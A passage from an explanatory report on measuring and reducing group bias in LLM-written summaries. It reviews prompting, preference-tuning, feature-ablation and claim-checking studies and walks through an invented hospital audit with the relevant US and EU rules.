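Masking also removes information that readers need. *LLMs Do Not See Age* treats the loss of patients' ages from medical summaries as a bias in itself, so masking age would cause the problem the study measures. An account of experiencing racism would make little sense without the person's race. Neutral pronouns can also make a text about a man and a woman ambiguous, because "they" could mean either. Apple's model made many of its unsupported guesses in texts with this kind of ambiguity.

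Masking mentions of race or gender would not help much if a summariser handles a group's dialect badly. Subbiah and colleagues found differences between groups even when their prompts did not state the person's race or gender, although the interviews may have revealed both.

### Asking the model to count first

To tell a model what share of the source each group wrote, the user must know those shares. REFER, a prompting method from Huang and colleagues, has the model work them out. The prompt tells the model to determine how many reviews are positive and how many are negative, then write a summary that reflects those numbers.

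The idea comes from psychology. People often reason badly about probabilities but do better with frequencies, such as "how many out of 100 cases?" The researchers suggest that counting could help a model similarly, by making clear what the numbers refer to, giving it figures to aim for and separating the analysis from the writing. They acknowledge that the process inside a model may be entirely different. A simpler explanation is that once the model has written "6 positive, 2 negative", those numbers become part of the text that influences its next words.

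The researchers tested five models on 900 sets of eight Amazon reviews and 900 sets of 30 political tweets. A third of the sets were balanced, and the rest had a 75% majority for one side or the other. The table shows the average shortfall in the groups' shares (the Unfair Error Rate, in percentage points) when the prompt also told the model to think step by step.

| Model | Reviews: no counting | Reviews: counting | Tweets: no counting | Tweets: counting |
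|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 7.99 | 7.85 | 8.68 | 8.47 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.82 | 7.44 | 8.58 | 8.44 |
| GPT-4o | 7.85 | 7.64 | 8.60 | 8.49 |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.76 | 7.98 | 8.67 | 8.40 |
| Llama 3 70B | 8.03 | 7.78 | 8.87 | 8.36 |

With a step-by-step instruction, counting reduced the shortfall in nine of ten comparisons, but never by more than about half a point. Without that instruction, counting slightly increased the shortfall in nine of ten. Telling the model to be fair, or that it was an unbiased person, also made counting more effective, but splitting the work between four cooperating agents gave mixed results.

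Llama 3 8B was the only model in the table whose results on reviews got worse with counting. In one example, it ignored the instruction to count and began by calling the reviews mixed. The 70B version began, "Out of 8 reviews, 4 are positive and 4 are negative." Huang and colleagues conclude that the method needs a model that follows complex instructions well. When they supplied the correct counts, the summaries were even fairer, so better counting might help.

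The measure may not be sensitive enough to show how well the method works. A model that gave each side exactly half of every summary, whatever the source, would have a shortfall of zero for balanced sets and 12.5 points for the others, an average of 8.3. Every figure in the table is close to 8.3, which suggests that the measured shares barely depended on the source, with or without counting.

A second measure uses a classifier to label each statement's political side. GPT-4o's scores on the political tweets are consistent with summaries that were about 80% left-leaning, even when three-quarters of the source tweets were pro-Republican. Counting would have reduced the left-leaning share to about 79%. The summaries were balanced by the first measure and strongly left-leaning by the second, but neither measure shows a large improvement. Huang and colleagues did not score the quality of the summaries.

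Huijzer and Chen tried more general instructions against bias. The most effective one gave the model rules about equal treatment, assigned it the role of an unbiased expert and listed steps to follow. In decisions about requests such as loans, it reduced the gap between the most and least favoured groups by about 27% on average. The researchers did not report whether the instructions reduced bias in summaries, because they had found too little of it there.

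### Training on fairer summaries

Developers can also train a model to prefer fairer summaries. In preference tuning, they show it two outputs for the same input and train it to favour one of them. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), calculates a margin for each pair:

m = β · log[π(S_c) ÷ π_ref(S_c)] − β · log[π(S_r) ÷ π_ref(S_r)]

Here S_c is the chosen summary and S_r is the rejected one. The model being trained assigns a summary probability π, and an unchanged copy assigns it π_ref. β controls the scale. Training increases the margin by making the chosen summary more likely relative to the rejected one, and it has the most effect on pairs whose margin is still small.

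Li and colleagues adapted DPO in a method called FairPO, which needs summaries that differ in fairness. The model first summarises the full set of texts, and the researchers use their coverage measure to find the most over-represented and most under-represented groups. They remove 10% of the texts, all from the over-represented group, and have the model write a second summary. For a third summary, they restore those texts and remove some from the under-represented group instead. The summaries with the best and worst Equal Coverage scores become the chosen and rejected examples.

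These pairs teach the model to balance each summary, but don't prevent a consistent skew across many. FairPO therefore keeps a running estimate of how strongly recent summaries over-represented each group, O, and under-represented it, U. For each group, the chosen summary gets this weight:

w = 2 ÷ [1 + (O ÷ U)^(C ÷ τ)]

C is positive if the summary over-represents the group and negative if it under-represents it, and τ controls how strongly the weights react. Suppose τ is 1 and under-representation has been twice as strong as over-representation, so O ÷ U is 0.5. A chosen summary with C = 1 then gets a weight of 1.33, while one with C = −1 gets 0.67, so training gives more weight to summaries that offset the recent skew. Rejected summaries are weighted the opposite way, so those that would have made the skew worse count most. The final weight is the average over all groups.

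Li and colleagues trained three models on product reviews and two collections of tweets, using 1,000 sets of texts from each. They compared FairPO with ordinary DPO, a prompt based on the groups' shares of the source, and OPTune, which gives more weight to pairs that differ more in fairness. The table gives average Equal Coverage (EC) and Coverage Parity (CP) scores, multiplied by 100; lower scores are fairer.

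| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: EC | CP | Mistral 7B: EC | CP | Gemma 2 9B: EC | CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5.14 | 1.30 | 5.12 | 1.57 | 5.11 | 1.35 |
| Prompt | 4.80 | 0.79 | 4.68 | 0.88 | 4.78 | 0.65 |
| DPO | 4.72 | 0.94 | 4.39 | 1.03 | 4.46 | 0.62 |
| OPTune | 4.54 | 0.69 | 4.17 | 0.65 | 4.35 | 0.65 |
| FairPO | 4.53 | 0.50 | 4.04 | 0.43 | 4.15 | 0.46 |

FairPO reduced the imbalance within single summaries (Equal Coverage) by 12% to 21%, and the consistent skew across summaries (Coverage Parity) by 62% to 73%. Its advantage over OPTune is mostly in Coverage Parity. Removing the changing weights made Coverage Parity worse for all three models. Removing texts to create training pairs was less clearly useful. Gemma's Coverage Parity score improved from 0.46 to 0.31 when its training pairs came from three ordinary summaries instead, though its Equal Coverage became slightly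 worse.

FairPO training did not noticeably reduce summary quality. A judge model compared summaries from before and after training on fluency, relevance and factual accuracy, and rated the later ones better slightly more often on all three for every model. The prompt reduced quality much more. For Gemma, the original summaries beat the prompted ones by 43 to 51 percentage points.

These results are stronger than REFER's, but Li and colleagues used Equal Coverage both to choose the training pairs and to score the trained models. In a small independent check on 30 pairs of summaries of Amazon reviews, annotators judged FairPO's summary fairer in 18 cases and ordinary DPO's in 9. Li and colleagues report this difference as significant, but a simple sign test on those counts gives a p-value of 0.12. The annotators also worked from much the same definition of fairness as in the earlier test of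 Equal Coverage, so this check has the same weakness.

The groups in the study were positive and negative reviewers, people on different political sides, and supporters and opponents of a cause. FairPO could work the same way for men and women or speakers of different dialects, but it would need labels for the training texts and an entailment model that works equally well for each group. The researchers trained each model on one kind of text and left training across several kinds to future work.

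### Changing the model's internal activity

Developers can try to find and switch off the part of a model's activity that represents race, instead of retraining the model. Ahsan and Wallace tested this with a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks down a model's activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for something people can recognise.

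Researchers used Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The feature that best predicted race responded to "African American", but also to words about cocaine, gunshot wounds and imprisonment. When they strengthened it, the share of patients the models rated at risk of becoming belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. The models' written explanations never gave race as a reason, so an auditor could not have found the problem by reading them.

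Switching the feature off worked fairly well when the models invented patients with a given condition. The table shows the share of invented patients who were Black.

| Condition | Before | With an instruction to avoid stereotypes | With the feature switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

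The result was very different when the models worked from a text about a patient. The researchers stated the patient's race as Black or white, and asked whether the patient was at risk of a condition or should receive pain medication. Switching off all the race features they had found made no difference in three of five tests and reduced the racial gap only slightly in the other two. A plain instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four tests. In the fifth, on cocaine abuse, it overcorrected, and the model suspected white patients more than Black patients.

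Ahsan and Wallace suggest that with a detailed note, race may be spread across many features and mixed with medical information, so removing more features could also remove facts about the patient. That risk is a serious limitation for summarisation, which always starts from a text. Neither kind of test involved summaries, but the one with real notes is closer to summarisation, and the method that needs fewer resources worked better in it.

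### Checking claims against the source

A developer can also correct a summary after the model has written it. A checking program splits the summary into individual claims, estimates whether the source supports each one, and deletes or rewrites those that appear unsupported. This should catch Jung Lee's false nationality and the unsupported claim about which client had tested positive. Steen and Markert linked much of the gender bias they found to hallucinations, so checking is a promising remedy for that bias too.

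No published study seems to have measured how much claim checking reduces bias for different groups. Such a study would have to count errors as well as compare each group's share of them. If a checker removed 90% of the men and 90% of the women that BART invented, Steen and Markert's hallucination score would hardly change, but readers would see only a tenth as many invented people.

A program that checks a summary's claims could also create a disparity if it recognises true claims from one group's posts more often than from another's. If it recognises 90% of the first group's true claims and 70% of the second's, and deletes everything it can't confirm, it would remove 10% of the first group's true claims and 30% of the second's.

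The remedy can't restore information that a summary omits, and it has little effect on the judgements a summary contains about someone. Nghiem and colleagues' study of CVs shows the second problem. They combined 1,073 synthetic CVs with real job advertisements and gave each applicant eight names, associated with men and women of four racial or ethnic groups. Four models wrote nearly a million summaries, each with three factual sentences and a fourth on how well the applicant suited the job.

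MiniCheck, a claim-checking program, scored the factual sentences as strongly supported. Its scores varied somewhat with the applicant's name, most of all in the third sentence, but mostly stayed above the threshold for counting a sentence as supported, so a claim checker would have flagged little to correct.

The names had more effect on the fourth sentence. The average differences were tiny, but the three open models sometimes changed the wording a lot. Describing the same applicant for a chief executive's job, Llama wrote of "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and of "staff management" under a Black man's. A program that rates how much a text presents someone as taking charge scored the two sentences 0.08 and 0.90 out of 1. Both descriptions could be true, so checking them against the CV wouldn't help.

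To see whether this mattered, the researchers had two models use Gemma's summaries to score applicants' suitability from 1 to 10. The table shows how often the scores for the eight versions of an applicant differed by at least two points.

| What the judge read | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Gemma as judge |
|---|---|---|
| The CV | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| Only the fourth sentence | 14.0% | 20.6% |
| The whole summary | 5.9% | 8.3% |

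With only the fourth sentence, the differences did not consistently favour any group, so a comparison of group averages would have missed them. Adding the factual sentences made the scores much more stable. Leaving out the fourth sentence might be better still, but the researchers did not test that.

Another proposed check doesn't require knowing anyone's group. A developer runs the summariser twice with the same name and sends the summary to a person if the wording of the judgement differs unusually much between the two runs. Between 72% and 88% of the cases that were very sensitive to a change of name were also this unstable when the name stayed the same. The check would miss the remaining 12% to 28%, where a large change appeared only with a different name.

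## Planning and reporting an audit

Suppose a US hospital wants a language model to condense its discharge notes, some of them ten pages long, into one-page summaries for patients' family doctors. Before launching it, the hospital wants to know whether the summaries are equally good for all its patients. The hospital and all the figures about its patients and its audit are invented.

The hospital needs a disaggregated evaluation, which reports performance separately for each group. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) sets out the choices involved and shows why an overall score isn't enough. A system that is right about all 90 people in one group and wrong about all 10 in another is still 90% accurate overall.

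### Which harm to test

Family doctors will act on the summaries, so the hospital worries most about missing instructions, such as a changed dose or a test result still to come. Its main measure is the share of summaries with a critical omission, which is the absence of at least one item the doctor needs to act on. The auditors also record invented facts and disparaging descriptions such as "non-compliant". Barocas and colleagues' guidance covers only gaps in performance, not stereotyping or demeaning language, so an audit that followed it alone could miss those descriptions.

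The guidance distinguishes confirmatory evaluations, which test hypotheses chosen in advance, from exploratory ones, which look for possible problems. A confirmatory evaluation has to account for everything else that could affect performance, which is so difficult that Barocas and colleagues consider most well-known disaggregated evaluations exploratory. The hospital plans only two confirmatory comparisons, between Black and white patients and between women and men. It will treat any other gap as a reason for further testing.

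The hospital's own quality team runs the audit with an outside statistician. Insiders usually know more about a system, while outsiders may be more credible but often see only its inputs and outputs. Testing before launch can prevent harm, but it can't show how often a doctor would notice that a summary had left something out. The hospital will study that in a later pilot.

### Which groups to compare

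The auditors sample 750 notes each from Black women, Black men, white women and white men. This gives them 1,500 notes per group for the main comparisons by race and by gender, and allows a rougher comparison of the four smaller groups. Barocas and colleagues recommend reporting results for intersections as well as single groups. They cite Gender Shades, which found that programs that classify gender from photographs had higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for women or darker-skinned people overall.

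The hospital discharges only about 40 Native American patients a year. If four of their summaries had critical omissions, the rate would be 10%, with a 95% interval from 4% to 23%, which is too wide for a useful comparison. The auditors instead read all 40 notes and summaries, which can find errors worth fixing but can't establish a disparity.

### Where group labels come from

A patient's own answer is the best source for race and ethnicity. The hospital's records mix patients' answers with guesses by staff, and 12% have no entry. The auditors ask patients to confirm or supply the information, explain why they want it, and let them decline. They report results for unlabelled patients in a separate row, because those patients may differ from the rest. For example, staff are less likely to have asked patients who arrived unconscious, whose notes may be unusually complicated.

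The hospital could also guess the missing labels. A common US method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines census data on the patient's surname with the racial mix of the patient's neighbourhood. It gives a probability for each of six racial and ethnic groups. An auditor can assign each patient to the likeliest group, or use the probabilities as weights:

weighted error rate for group a = Σ P_i(a) · error_i ÷ Σ P_i(a)

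Here P_i(a) is the probability that patient i belongs to group a, and error_i is 1 if the summary has a critical omission and 0 if not.

Both methods can distort a disparity. Suppose 1,000 patients live in a northern district and 4,000 in a southern one. In the north, 80% of patients are Black and 20% white; in the south, 5% are Black and 95% white. The auditor guesses race from address alone. The table compares the true gap between Black and white patients, in percentage points, with the gap the auditor would find using each method.

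| Omission rates | True gap | Likeliest group | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% for Black patients, 10% for white patients, in both districts | 10.0 | 7.5 | 5.6 |
| 20% in the north, 10% in the south, for both races | 7.5 | 10.0 | 7.5 |

In the first case, both methods mix the two groups' results, so the gap looks smaller than it is. In the second, assigning each patient to their likeliest group exaggerates the gap, because it counts Black patients in the south as white, and those patients get better summaries. Weighting gives the right answer there because race makes no difference to summary quality once address is taken into account.

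Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, generally prefer probabilities to single labels because they retain more information, although single labels come closer in the first case above. They also derived a formula for the distortion in a group's weighted rate. For error rates it is:

distortion = [ (1 − w) · r · ε − w · (1 − r) · ε′ ] ÷ s

Here w is the group's weighted error rate, r is the error rate for all patients, and s is the group's true share of patients. ε is the amount by which the probabilities overstate the group's share of the summaries with errors, and ε′ is the corresponding amount for the summaries without errors.

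In the first case, the weighted rate for Black patients is 16.5%, the overall rate is 12% and Black patients make up 20% of the total. The probabilities imply that 27.5% of the faulty summaries are about Black patients, but the true share is 33.3%, so ε is −0.058. For the other summaries, the implied share is 19.0% and the true share is 18.2%, so ε′ is 0.008. The formula gives a distortion of −3.5 points, and subtracting this from 16.5% gives the true rate of 20%.

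An auditor doesn't know ε or ε′, because calculating them requires the missing labels. Wastvedt and colleagues therefore try a range of plausible values and report the lowest and highest corrected rates, with bootstrap intervals. Asking a random sample of patients for their race could narrow the range of plausible values. If the corrected rates are still consistent with both a negligible gap and a serious one, the auditor can't determine from guessed labels which is correct.

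### Privacy

An auditor can't measure a racial gap in real notes without some information about race, but collecting it creates a record that someone could leak or misuse. Barocas and colleagues note that some people may not want such an evaluation, whatever its benefits, which raises the question of who gets to decide. The hospital in the invented example keeps the race labels apart from the notes, gives only the statistician access to both, and plans to delete the link between them after the retest.

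European Union law gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data, including race and health. The AI Act makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act*, providers of high-risk systems may process such data only as far as strictly necessary, with safeguards, and only if other data, such as synthetic data, would not be effective. IAPP's *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR*, written about an earlier version of the rule, calls strict necessity "a high legal hurdle" and says that organisations must keep checking whether they still need the data.

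According to Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection*, a July 2026 amendment extended the exception to other providers and to deployers, the organisations that use a system. The National Law Review reported that, while the amendment was still a proposal, the EU's data protection bodies had recommended keeping the strict-necessity test and clearly limiting the exception's scope.

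A regulator might ask an auditor who relies on this exception why they need race labels, since matched pairs don't require any real patient's race. The auditor can answer that matched pairs miss gaps caused by differences between real notes.

### Design and scores

The hospital therefore tests the summariser on the 3,000 real notes and on matched pairs made from 600 notes.

Barocas and colleagues describe three ways to deal with other factors that affect performance: using data that reflect real conditions, holding the factors constant, or covering a range of values. Holding them constant can hide a problem, as when a face detector tested only in good light seems to work equally well for all skin tones. Testing only short notes could mislead the hospital in the same way, so its sample includes notes of all lengths from all wards.

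Clinicians list the critical items in each note before they see the summary, then check which ones it contains. The same clinicians assess every group's notes, without seeing the patient's recorded race. At ten minutes a note, assessing the 3,000 real notes takes 500 hours. A language-model judge would reduce that time, but clinicians would still have to check its accuracy for each group.

### Screening for unexpected differences

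These scores cover only problems the auditors anticipated. To find others, they borrow a two-stage screen from *Equitable Intelligence in Practice* (Wang, Clark and Peña, 2026), an audit of language models that answer library users' questions. First, a classifier predicts the user's group from the model's answer. If it does better than chance, the answers differ between groups in some way. The researchers then identify the words responsible, and people judge whether the difference matters.

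Wang and colleagues signed the questions with names chosen to represent two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. They collected 5,000 answers from each of three models, half for academic libraries and half for public ones, in five runs per setting. They then trained three types of classifier on four runs, using the 50 most frequent content words, to predict the groups in the fifth.

None of the 18 tests for race was significant. For sex, two classifiers beat chance on Llama 3.1's academic answers, by 3.6 and 5.8 percentage points. Only the word "dear" met the researchers' thresholds for significance and size. Llama used "Dear" with the person's name in 66% of answers to women and 48% of answers to men. The researchers consider this a mild difference in style and recommend that librarians and community members judge such findings.

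The result for race is less reassuring than it looks. One classifier identified race from the public-library answers of another model, Ministral 8B, with accuracy 3.1 percentage points above the 16.7% expected by chance. The significance test had little power because it used only five accuracy figures, one for each run. Treating the 2,500 guesses as independent puts this result about 4.1 standard errors above chance, compared with 3.6 for the smaller of the two significant sex results. The screen also compares only word use, so it can't show whether one group received less accurate answers.

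The hospital uses the screen only on its matched pairs, with names and pronouns masked, because in summaries of real notes a classifier could recognise men from mentions of prostate cancer, which a good summary should include. On these pairs, the classifier guesses the patient's sex correctly 56% of the time, mainly because the model uses the word "pleasant" more often for women. A panel of clinicians and patients decides that the word is unlikely to affect care but has no place in a summary, and asks the developer to remove it.

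### What gap matters, and what follows

Before anyone sees the results, the same panel sets a tolerance of 3 percentage points. The hospital discharges about 3,000 Black patients a year, so a gap of that size would mean that about 90 more of them had a critical omission in their summaries than if their rate matched white patients'. The auditors use this tolerance in an equivalence test with 90% intervals and collect more notes if the result is inconclusive.

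If a comparison fails, the developer must fix the summariser and the hospital must retest it before launch. Any omission that could have caused serious injury leads to an immediate investigation, regardless of the average results. After launch, the hospital retests every year, or sooner if the model or the format of the notes changes or doctors report a cluster of errors.

| Comparison | Critical omissions | Gap (points) | 90% interval | Verdict |
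|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white patients, real notes | 13.4% and 8.0% | 5.4 | 3.6 to 7.2 | Fail |
| Women and men, real notes | 10.8% and 10.6% | 0.2 | −1.7 to 2.1 | Pass |
| Black- and white-associated names, matched pairs | 9.3% and 9.0% | 0.3 | −0.8 to 1.4 | Pass |

Changing the name makes little difference, so the racial gap must come mostly from the notes. The auditors find that Black patients' notes are longer on average, because more of these patients moved between wards, and that the model omits more from long notes. Adjusting for length reduces the gap to 1.6 points. The summariser still fails the audit, because patients would experience the full gap whatever its cause. If the auditors had used only matched pairs, the hospital would have launched the summariser without finding the gap.

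The developer changes the program to summarise each ward's part of the note separately before combining them. The auditors retest it on 3,000 new notes because the developer has already used the old ones to find the fault. The omission rates are now 6.8% for Black patients and 6.0% for white patients. The interval for the gap runs from −0.7 to 2.3 points, so the summariser passes.

### When a summariser falls under the law

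New York City's Local Law 144 covers tools used in hiring and promotion, so it would not apply to discharge summaries. The New York City Administrative Code (2021) limits it to tools that produce "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation, and that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Under the Rules of the City of New York's *§ 5-300 Definitions*, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The rules exclude tools that only translate or transcribe text, but don't mention summaries. A plain CV summary is therefore probably outside the law. A summary that rates the candidate or recommends an interview is probably covered if the employer uses it in one of these three ways.

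Under New York City law, an employer can use a covered automated employment decision tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate to get an "impact ratio", and calculates this by sex, race or ethnicity, and their intersections. If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. The city's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2023), prohibits the use of inferred group labels. It also says the law requires no particular action after a bad result, although discrimination laws still apply.

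The auditor may leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but must justify this and still report the group's size and selection or scoring rate. Leaving out a small group can be sensible because a single selection can change its ratio considerably. In an example from the Rules of the City of New York's *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, 17 of 2,571 applicants are Native American women, and the tool selects seven of them, for an impact ratio of 0.79. One more selection would raise the ratio to 0.90.

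But a percentage is a poor test of whether a group is too small. In the rules' other example, four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men make up 2.4% of 168 applicants, so the auditor can't leave them out. With 100,000 applicants, an auditor could leave out a group of 1,900, which is large enough for a fairly precise estimate.

The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for likely biases and take measures against them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) amended the Act in July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules for high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services now apply from 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems embedded in regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028.

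A summariser that assesses job applicants would probably be high-risk under the employment heading. A tool that only shortens CVs is a less clear case, because the Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, unless they profile people. If the invented hospital were in the EU, its summariser would probably be high-risk only as a medical device that needed outside approval, and the 2028 date would then apply. That would depend largely on its intended purpose, because software meant to guide diagnosis or treatment is more likely to count as a medical device than software that only condenses records.

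### What the report should state

Barocas and colleagues argue that evaluators should document their choices and the trade-offs behind them, so that others can interpret the results. For a summariser, the report should state:

- the model and version, the prompt and settings, and the dates of the tests
- the harm tested, how people will use the summaries, and which comparisons the auditors chose in advance
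- who carried out and paid for the audit, and their links to the developer
- where the sources came from, and which ones the auditors left out and why
- where the group labels came from, how many were missing, and the results for people without one
- for guessed labels, the method and the range of corrected results
- the number of sources and summaries for each group and intersection, including those too small to compare
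- the audit design and, for matched pairs, exactly what changed between versions
- who or what scored the summaries, and how accurate the scoring was for each group
- each group's average or error rate and the spread of its scores
- every gap with its confidence interval, before and after any adjustment
- how many comparisons the auditors made, and how they corrected for this
- the tolerance, who set it and why, and the verdict, including "insufficient information"
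- examples of the most serious errors, without details that could identify anyone
- harms, groups and conditions that the audit did not test
- what the developer changed, the results of the retest, and what will trigger the next one
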